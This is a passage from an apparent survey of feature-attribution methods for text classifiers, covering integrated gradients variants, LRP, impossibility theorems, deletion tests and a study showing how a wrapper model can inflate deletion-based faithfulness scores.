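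Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to solve this by bending the path toward real words. Starting from a word's embedding, their method looks for a suitable word among its neighbors. It then adjusts any number in the neighbor's embedding that does not lie between the corresponding numbers of the current point and the baseline. The adjusted point becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the neighbor. Because every number must move steadily toward its baseline value, this adjustment is necessary, but it leaves most points on the path near real words rather than exactly on them. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2, the new path reduced the average distance to the nearest word by about a third.

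Sanyal and Ren tested three BERT-type models on three sets of movie reviews. Their method beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations, on nearly every measure. For DistilBERT on IMDB, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.32. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.23 and the new method scored at most 0.20.

Their other results leave some doubt about why the method works. Closeness to real words correlated only weakly with better scores. When they replaced the search with a random choice from the whole vocabulary, the method kept most of its advantage on IMDB. On the log-odds measure (lower is better), DistilBERT scored −0.45 with ordinary integrated gradients, −0.83 with random words, and −0.88 with the best search.

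The gains did not fully replicate. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) reran both methods while testing their own. For BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, Sanyal and Ren had reported that the new path raised comprehensiveness from 0.20 to 0.27, but in the rerun the new path lowered it from 0.25 to 0.23. For DistilBERT on IMDB, where Sanyal and Ren had reported a large gain, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.21 to 0.22. Ordinary integrated gradients was better on every measure on a question-answering dataset, but the new path kept a clear advantage on SST-2.

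Sinha Roy and Kundu also found a possible reason. Scores along any such path satisfy completeness in theory, but a program has to approximate the path with a limited number of steps, and the steps along the bent path are large and uneven. The median error in the total was 44% for BERT on SST-2 and 110% on IMDB, while Sanyal and Ren had aimed for an average below 5%. Adding more steps does not reliably help, because it lengthens the path instead of filling in the gaps.

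Sinha Roy and Kundu's own method chooses words near evenly spaced points on the straight line. It did better than both earlier methods in most of their tests, but they had also changed the baseline from padding tokens to mask tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the path. Some later users have kept the straight path. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) dismissed the bent path, saying it was computationally demanding and did not consistently improve results for RoBERTa. They relied on Sanyal and Ren's figures and did not run it themselves.

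### Layer-wise relevance propagation against leave-one-out

The corrections for transformers make gradient times input a form of LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such methods can replace leave-one-out, which is much slower. The two give identical scores in a purely linear network, and the paper investigates where in a transformer their scores begin to differ.

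AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, because the method divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For example, $f = x_1x_2x_3$ has an output of 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to $x_1x_2$, which it then divides equally, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are (12, 6, 6), although the two networks have the same output for every input. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

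The LRP scores are smaller than 24 because LRP divides the output among the inputs, while leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each one, so the difference is not in itself an error. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero give each input a share of 8. However, the LRP scores again depend on how the network computes the function, here on where the brackets are placed, so the input that appears to matter most would differ between the networks.

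To see whether this happens in a trained model, You et al. built two small attention networks without the softmax function, which let them reorder the multiplications. The networks shared the same weights and recognized handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. A method can therefore give the same scores regardless of the order of multiplication and still poorly predict the effect of removing an input. Ordinary transformers have a softmax function between the multiplications, which prevents this reordering.

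The softmax function is the other source of disagreement between LRP and leave-one-out. AttnLRP passes relevance back through it with a linear approximation, which can be poor when removing a token changes the attention weights a lot. You et al. compared AttnLRP with the method of Ali et al., which holds the attention weights constant and so passes no relevance through the softmax function. They used BERT on SST and IMDB, and included attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out and its gap in a deletion test. The gap is larger when removing low-scoring words first does less damage than removing high-scoring words first.

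| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On SST, holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers of BERT. On IMDB, holding the weights constant made almost no difference, perhaps because words in longer reviews overlap more in meaning. Integrated gradients had practically no correlation with leave-one-out on either dataset. None of the methods would be a safe substitute for removing each word.

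But the deletion results make it hard to treat leave-one-out as the right standard for every purpose. Both versions of LRP had larger gaps than leave-one-out, and on IMDB the gaps were more than twice as large. The deletion test removes more and more words together, so redundant words that score near zero under leave-one-out can still affect the result. A method that correlates poorly with leave-one-out is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing single words, but it may still rank words well for removal in groups.

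## Impossibility proofs: what a score can fail to tell about the model

Shapley values and integrated gradients gave credit to both of the redundant words of praise, but they too can give a score of zero to a word that matters. Suppose a classifier computes

$$f = \text{good} \times (1 - 2 \times \text{not}),$$

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is 1 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone, and −1 for "not good".

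In "not good", the Shapley value is 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". Adding "good" first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after "not" lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the two effects cancel. Adding "not" first has no effect, while adding it second lowers the output by 2, so its average effect is −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, because the gradient for "good" is positive on the first half of the path and equally negative on the second.

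Yet removing "good" changes the output from −1 to 0, so its zero score does not show that the classifier ignores it. A classifier that computes $f = -\text{not}$ really does ignore "good", and its output and scores for this phrase are the same:

| | good × (1 − 2 × not) | −not |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "not good" | −1 | −1 |
| Score of "good" (both methods) | 0 | 0 |
| Score of "not" (both methods) | −1 | −1 |
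| Output after removing "good" | 0 | −1 |
| Output after removing "not" | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the output and the scores cannot tell which of the two classifiers produced them. People still draw conclusions from scores at or near zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

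### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that pairs of models like these exist for every method that is both complete and linear, and for almost any question about how a model behaves near an input. Completeness has the same meaning as before, except that when a method uses many baseline inputs, the model's average output on them replaces the baseline output. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

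The theorem treats reading an explanation as a statistical test. A user wants to decide which of two descriptions fits the model's behavior when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value. For example, the user may want to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, or whether it changes at all. The user sees only the scores and may apply any rule to them, including a randomized one. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of a correct decision across all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is its lowest probability across all models that fit the second.

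A user who ignores the scores and picks the second description with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

No rule therefore comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its actual value, and that the baseline has some weight outside the neighborhood in question. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior in question near the input with any simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

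### Bending the model away from the input

The proof keeps the model unchanged near the input and changes it elsewhere until the score has the desired value. Suppose a model has one feature, whose value is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and we want to know whether the output rises or falls between 0.8 and 1.2. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$.

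Model A is $f(x) = x$, which rises everywhere. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$, then follows $2 - x$ until $x = 1.2$, so it falls around the input. Both models output 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 1 at the input, $x = 1$, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Changing model B's output at the baseline could give the feature any other score without affecting the model's behavior near the input. For several features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up functions of this kind, and because the attribution method is linear, they can set each score separately.

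This worst-case result rules out a guarantee for all models in the class, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary model's scores would mislead someone. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over some very simple models. One family is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the slope is $2a - 1$, which is positive if $a$ is above 0.5. If the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 4. The score and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of these models.

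### Tests on trained networks, and asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained neural networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They then used the attribution scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

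The tests involve fairly small changes, which favors gradients. The results confirm that shares of the output, which SHAP and integrated gradients measure, are a poor substitute for sensitivities. The results provide less evidence about text, because none of the datasets contained text and deleting a word is a much bigger change than moving one pixel by 10% of its range.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying the model to find out. For example, to learn whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, a program can try random changes to those pixels and watch the output. If the output never changes faster than the input, the program needs about 20,000 queries to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows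 exponentially with the number of features that change together. Under the same conditions, a single feature requires five queries.

Leave-one-out tests deletions directly by removing a word and querying the model again. One extra query shows how the model's output changes when "good" is deleted from "not good", and no attribution score can improve on that answer. Choosing which edits to test is difficult because a 20-word text has 20 single-word deletions, 190 two-word deletions and 1,140 three-word deletions. Direct queries therefore work best for people who know which edits they care about.

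### What carries over to words

The proof does not cover features that record only whether a word is present or absent, because it relies on changing the model between the input and the baseline, and a feature with two values has none in between. Its counterexamples are also sums of separate functions, one for each feature. If a classifier of present-or-absent words has that form and the baseline is the empty text, every complete and linear method gives each word a score exactly equal to the effect of removing it. The scores for "not good" fail instead because the two words interact.

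For Shapley values, interactions are enough to reach the same conclusion. In a text of $n$ words, the Shapley formula gives the effect of removing word $i$ from the full text a weight of only $1/n$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big] + \text{terms for texts that lack other words too}.$$

In a 20-word review, the effect of deleting a word from the full text has a weight of 5% in that word's Shapley value. The other 95% depends on the model's outputs for texts that are missing other words. If the classifier could combine words in any way, those outputs could be anything, so a word could have any score regardless of the effect of removing it. This too is a worst case. In a trained classifier, a word may have much the same effect in the shortened texts as in the full one, and then its Shapley value is a good guide to the effect of removing it.

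Replacing a word is closer to what the theorem covers. A position in a text can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to work for discrete features with "more than a few distinct values". Suppose a classifier adds up a separate contribution $f_j$ from each position $j$, and the baseline is a mask token. The score of "good" is then $f_j(\text{good}) - f_j(\text{mask})$. This does not depend on $f_j(\text{great})$, so the score cannot be used to predict what would happen if "great" replaced "good".

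Embeddings come closer still, since they consist of continuous numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, such as all the numbers in one token's embedding. The theorem covers every way of interpreting the scores, including adding them up to get one score per word, as integrated gradients does. So a word's integrated-gradients score does not guarantee anything about how the classifier responds to small changes in the word's embedding.

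But real edits don't move embeddings by small amounts. Another word's embedding may be further away than the baseline in some dimensions, which violates an assumption of the theorem. And if removing a word means moving its embedding to the baseline, the theorem doesn't cover removal, because its neighborhood excludes the baseline by design. For removal, the small "not good" example is better evidence than the theorem.

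### Correlated features and the choice of model

Scores that are right about one model may be wrong about another model trained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied this problem for collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that one largely predicts the other. They rank features by global importance, usually the average size of a feature's score over many inputs, and consider three properties:

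- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature A above feature B whenever A has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one of every two features above the other. This has nothing to do with scores that sum to the output.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features A and B, one model scores A higher and another scores B higher. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first for the second model. But that model scores B higher, so the ranking is not faithful to it.

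Caraker and colleagues verified this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, as part of a set of 305 theorems. This makes the logic certain, but it can't establish that models will disagree about the order for any particular dataset. They have a good argument for the case of perfect symmetry. If A and B play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. Their claim that standard training procedures will always produce such disagreements relies on a step they argue only informally.

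Instability requires features that are both correlated and similarly important, as their own data illustrate. In 50 models of a breast cancer dataset, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed order in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. In a dataset of consumer loans, no correlated pair was unstable, although one had a correlation of 0.86. Instability is common in tabular data. Of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, 68% had at least one correlated pair that changed order in more than 10% of models.

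Shapley values satisfy both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. That theorem concerns what can be inferred about a model from its attribution scores. The collinearity theorem of Caraker and colleagues addresses a different problem, since it applies even when the scores describe each model perfectly.

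Most of the evidence for the collinearity theorem comes from tabular data and decision-tree models. The logic applies equally to the words of a single text. If two classifiers rank the same two words in opposite orders, no single ranking can be faithful to both. How often this premise holds for text is less clear. In a test on newsgroup messages with word-frequency features, only two pairs of words passed the 10% threshold. A later section covers the disagreement between retrained text classifiers.

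Redundant words are only partly like collinear features. "Superb" and "wonderful" may be redundant within one review, but they need not be correlated across the training data, since many reviewers use one and not the other. When they aren't correlated, a classifier can learn each word's weight separately. In the earlier example, a single model treats the two words alike, so equal scores describe it faithfully and there is no ranking to reverse.

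"Posting" and "Host", from the newsgroup classifier described at the start, are much closer to collinear features. Both belong to the header field "NNTP-Posting-Host", so they usually appear together. One classifier could rely only on "Posting" and another only on "Host", with nearly identical predictions. Faithful explanations of the two classifiers would differ. The first explanation wouldn't show that deleting "Posting" from the training data would fix the problem, because a retrained classifier could use "Host" instead.

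Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores across 25 or more models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. This gives a stable account of what models trained the same way tend to learn. It doesn't explain why a classifier already in use made a particular prediction, because that classifier may rely entirely on one of the tied features.

### When a gradient score is provably faithful

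The positive results concern gradients, which are unaffected by a distant baseline. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, proved that for differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs, a nonzero gradient has the right sign for small enough changes. If the gradient is positive, slightly increasing the feature raises the output and slightly decreasing it lowers the output. No other method with this guarantee can give a score of the opposite sign. The gradient is also the only score whose error in predicting the change in output shrinks faster than the change in input.

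A "small enough" change can be very small. Potyka and colleagues describe a classifier whose probability is the sigmoid of $x^2$. At $x = -0.5$, the probability is 0.56 and the gradient is negative. Raising $x$ to 0 does lower the probability, to 0.50, but raising it to 1 increases the probability to 0.73. The closer $x$ is to 0 from below, the shorter the distance over which the gradient's sign correctly predicts whether the probability rises or falls.

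This distance depends on the model as well as the input. Bilodeau and colleagues state a similar guarantee for gradients that uses one distance for all differentiable models, but their proof chooses the distance separately for each model. No single distance can work for all differentiable models, because a model can be flat at the input and still change sharply a little further away.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define the role of such background knowledge precisely. They start with all the models that a user considers possible and that make the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that these models could produce. An explanation can meet this weak requirement and still tell the user little, so failing it is a serious flaw.

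Gradients fail this test if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, even with a known limit on how steep it can be. They also fail for linear functions with tiny wiggles, like the rippled function in the previous section. They pass for exactly linear functions, and for functions with limits on both the size of the gradient and how fast it changes. Similarly, SHAP is informative for decision trees if their depth has a known limit, but not if they can be arbitrarily deep. Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results hold even if the user collects any finite number of explanations.

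A limit on how fast the gradient changes makes it possible to calculate how far one can trust it. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then for any change $h$ in the input,

$$\big|f(x+h) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot h\big| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|h\|^2.$$

For a function of one input, the gradient is guaranteed to have the right sign for changes smaller than $2|f'(x)|/\beta$. For the rippled function $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, $\beta$ is 250 and the slope at $x = 1$ is about 5.8, so the guarantee only covers changes smaller than about 0.05, while reducing $x$ to zero is a change of 1.

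Potyka and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for monotonic classifiers, in which each feature always pushes the output in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. For these classifiers, a nonzero gradient has the right sign for changes of any size, except over stretches where the output stays constant. The word "not" breaks monotonicity because it reverses the effect of "good". Even for a monotonic classifier, the guarantee covers only the sign. In the earlier saturation example, the word with the larger removal effect had a gradient of zero. The definition does not restrict zero scores, so a method that gave every word a zero would also satisfy it.

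The size of the gradient reliably shows how much removing a word changes the output if the output is linear in each word while the others stay fixed. In logistic regression on the presence or absence of words, the gradient of the logit is the word's weight, which is also the amount by which removing the word lowers the logit. The "not good" classifier also meets this condition. Gradient times input gives "good" −1 and "not" −2, which are exactly the removal effects that Shapley values and integrated gradients failed to give. But these scores add up to −3, while the output differs from that of the empty text by only −1, so they are not correct shares of that difference.

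Potyka and colleagues also tested several methods on logistic regression models, whose weights are known, using three tabular datasets. The average rank correlation with the weights was 1.00 for gradients and at least 0.97 for LIME, but between −0.07 and 0.27 for SHAP. They count this as a failure of SHAP, but in a linear model a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so even exact Shapley values need not follow the order of the weights.

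They attribute the noisy gradients that others have found in language tasks to the discrete nature of words, and suggest LIME as a natural alternative for discrete features. BERT is differentiable with respect to its embeddings, so their guarantee for small changes applies to it. The guarantee would also cover deleting or replacing a word only if there were a limit on how fast the gradient changes over the distance between two real embeddings. Günther and colleagues proved their results for tabular data and left text and language models to future research.

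## Deletion tests: removing the highlighted words from the input

A deletion test evaluates an attribution method by removing the words it ranks highest and measuring how the classifier's output changes. If the classifier relied on those words, its confidence should fall. Leave-one-out also removes words, but a deletion test removes them in groups to evaluate a whole ranking. Deletion tests have become the standard check on faithfulness, partly because they work on any text classifier and don't require people to judge the highlights.

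### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Most deletion tests use two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

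Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better. Sufficiency can be negative, because a classifier is sometimes more confident when given only the highlighted words than when given the full text.

Both measures depend on how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It corresponds to the area between the original output and the falling curve on a graph of the output against the number of words removed.

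Suppose a classifier adds 0.4 to its output for "moving", 0.3 for "funny", 0.2 for "clever" and 0.1 for "short", and a review contains all four words. The output is 1, and the correct attributions are those four numbers. If the explanation highlights only "moving", comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.6. If it highlights "moving" and "funny", they are 0.7 and 0.3. Removing the words one at a time, highest score first, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, so the AOPC for comprehensiveness is 0.75.

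Even perfect attributions therefore score only 0.75 here. The worst possible ranking, which removes "short" first and "moving" last, gives drops of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and an AOPC of 0.5. A reader who doesn't know that this is the minimum for this classifier could mistake a comprehensiveness of 0.5 for a respectable score.

Published scores also use different averages. Some researchers average over every number of removed words, as in this example, while others remove a few set percentages of the words and average the results, or use a single percentage. Even for the same four words, sufficiency can depend on which cases are averaged. Keeping the top one, two, three and four words gives an average drop of 0.25. Removing words one at a time from the bottom of the ranking until none are left gives 0.5, because this average includes the empty text instead of the full one.

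### Early rankings of attribution methods

DeYoung and colleagues tried the measures on gradients, LIME, attention weights and random scores. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On movie reviews it scored 0.19, compared with 0.14 for gradients, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. They called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

A year later, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) made a larger comparison and ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order. It tested nine variants of six methods on three kinds of classifier: BERT, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a convolutional network, which reads text through short sliding windows. Each kind was represented by five copies trained from different random starts. The classifiers labeled movie reviews, tweets,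 and pairs of sentences from e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

For each method, Atanasova and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 10% of tokens with mask tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. They measured the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at every step and computed the area under the curve of these scores. A small area means that performance fell early, as it should if the ranking is good. The table gives some of the results for BERT.

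| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Leave-one-out (zero embedding) | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient saliency (L2 norm) | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient times input (L2 norm) | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient times input (mean) | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |

Atanasova and colleagues' conclusion that gradient-based methods were the most faithful is too general, because the result depends on how one reduces the gradient to a single number per word. The mean of gradient times input, which ranks words in the same order as the dot product defined earlier, did no better than random. The L2 norm of the same products gave the best result on two of the three datasets. Ali and colleagues later found that the dot product did much better than random with other transformers and a different removal procedure,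 so its failure here may not be general.

On the movie reviews, no method clearly beat a random ranking for BERT. The test set had only 199 reviews, and the gradient results varied by about nine points between the five copies. The reviews averaged more than 800 tokens. Removing one word from such a long text barely changes the output, so leave-one-out ranks most words by tiny differences. That could explain a result close to random, but not one 20 points worse than random.

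The two studies rank LIME and gradients in opposite orders, even on the same dataset (e-SNLI) and with classifiers built on BERT. In *ERASER*, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.44 and that of gradients was 0.18, while in the later study gradients were ahead of LIME by ten points. The results may differ because *ERASER* put an LSTM on top of BERT, measured probabilities instead of F1 scores, and never removed more than half of the text. Whatever the cause, neither ranking holds in general.

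Those experiments are from 2019 and 2020, but researchers still use the same measures for much larger models. The 2025 tests of GIM, described earlier, applied these measures to language models with billions of parameters, and again no method performed best in every setting.

### Texts with gaps

A review with a fifth of its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the text in a normal training set, and a classifier may respond to it unpredictably. Critics of deletion tests have long argued that a drop in confidence could therefore come from the unusual input rather than the loss of important words.

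In 2021, Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, rejected this version of the argument and proposed another. They point out that, for a single trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the drop. A model trained on such texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different model from the one being explained.

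Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs far from that data, the output also depends on the random starting weights and on settings the developer chose for other reasons. In their example, a BERT model is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Explaining a prediction involves replacing the word with a mask token, which the model never saw while learning the task.

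Suppose two copies of this model both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The measured importance of "superb" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Both numbers correctly describe how masking changes the output, but few readers would guess that the difference between them comes entirely from the mask token.

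How words are removed affects the size of this problem. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa, using ten copies of each model and two datasets, SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (movie-review sentences). With each method, they removed the same randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80% of tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the tokens were the same, any difference in accuracy had to come from the method.

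| Way of removing a token | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop the model's attention from reaching it | Among the two best |
| Replace it with a mask token | Among the two best |
| Cut it out and close the gap | Up to 4.7 points below the best (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Set its embedding to zero | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
| Average over words that a language model suggests | Often more than 10 points below the best |

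Hase and colleagues treat higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text is less out-of-distribution. This is reasonable for the first four removal methods, which all leave a gap or close one, but less convincing for the last, which uses a language model to fill the gap. If the model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "terrible", it may reverse the meaning, and accuracy would then fall even though the new text is perfectly natural.

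One proposed solution is to include damaged texts in training. Each batch contains a second copy of every text with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The next section covers this approach and the retraining of classifiers after deletion.

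Training on damaged texts also changed the deletion scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 percentage points. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to get on normally trained models because damaged texts easily push those models' confidence close to 0 or 1. If so, part of a typical comprehensiveness score reflects the classifier's erratic response to missing words.

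### Searching for a high score

If a good deletion score is the goal, one can look for it directly. Hase and colleagues tried random search, which picks sets of words at random, computes the deletion score of each, and keeps the best. They also designed a method called parallel local search, which starts from ten random sets and keeps making small changes, accepting those that improve the score. Every method had the same computing budget, typically 1,000 passes through the model for each explanation. These are some of their results for normally trained BERT models, in percentage points:

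| Method | Comprehensiveness, SNLI | Sufficiency, SNLI | Comprehensiveness, BoolQ | Sufficiency, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 34.0 | 43.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| LIME | 82.2 | 20.0 | 52.0 | 2.2 |
| Random search | 87.4 | −1.5 | 55.8 | −0.6 |
| Parallel local search | 88.0 | −1.7 | 72.8 | −1.2 |

Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, and both did much better than integrated gradients. LIME has an advantage in such tests because it fits its scores to the classifier's outputs on texts with words missing, which is close to what the tests measure. Integrated gradients divides the output among the words using gradients along a path of embeddings. Even if it divides the output well, ranking the words by their shares may not give a good order for deleting them.

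The search results are valid and useful for someone who wants to know which words to delete, because they answer that question directly, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But the search method defines a good explanation by its deletion score, so a high score can't also be independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Confidence in leftover words

Searching for words to keep can produce odd results. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues used a method they called input reduction. They started with the full text and repeatedly removed the word that gradient times input ranked lowest, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They also tried removing other low-ranked words at each step to find even shorter inputs that kept the prediction.

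One of their models was given a passage about how Nikola Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction then shortened the question to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

Leftovers this short were typical. They averaged 2.3 words for the questions about passages and 1.5 words for SNLI, where Feng and colleagues shortened only the second sentence of each pair. The leftovers meant little to people. On pairs where the first sentence implied the second, people's accuracy fell from 76% to 28%. Given a choice between the leftovers and the same number of random words, they split almost evenly. The models were older than BERT. Most of the detailed results come from tasks with two inputs, but sentiment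 classifiers behaved similarly.

By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0. A deletion test would rate it as an excellent explanation. Feng and colleagues think the models are overconfident because training never taught them to be unsure about meaningless inputs. If so, the high confidence shows how the model treats fragments and may reveal little about why it answered the full question as it did.

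Overconfidence may not fully explain these results. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the SNLI leftovers to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction for 81% of them. Random quirks of one network are unlikely to carry over so well. Some of the leftovers may be shortcuts that both models learned from the same data. In that case the explanation would be faithful, even though people's confusion shows that it is implausible.

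Input reduction also showed that removing a word can change how the remaining words rank. In one example, "advertisement" went from the most important word in a question to the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. A deletion test normally ranks the words only once, on the full text, so after a few removals the ranking may no longer fit the text that remains. Even a method that ranked the words in the full text correctly can therefore score lower.

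### Gaming the scores

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can greatly raise deletion scores without improving any explanation. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. The method works because texts with words removed are easy to recognize.

They trained a second BERT model to distinguish full texts, highlighted words alone, and texts without their highlighted words. For the two kinds of partial text, it also learned to identify the class that the original classifier had predicted. They then combined the two models in a wrapper that passes full texts to the original classifier and returns its normal prediction. If the second model detects highlighted words alone, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for the predicted class, and if it detects a text without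 its highlighted words, the wrapper returns 0.

On ordinary texts, the predictions and the explanations stay essentially the same. Only the scores change. These are the results for comprehensiveness when the top 10% of tokens count as highlighted:

| Explanation | Movie reviews | With wrapper | BoolQ | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
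| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, randomly chosen words score 0.65 on movie reviews, far above the 0.38 that LIME scores without it. Sufficiency improves much less on these reviews, because the original classifier is already 86% confident on average when given only the highlighted words.

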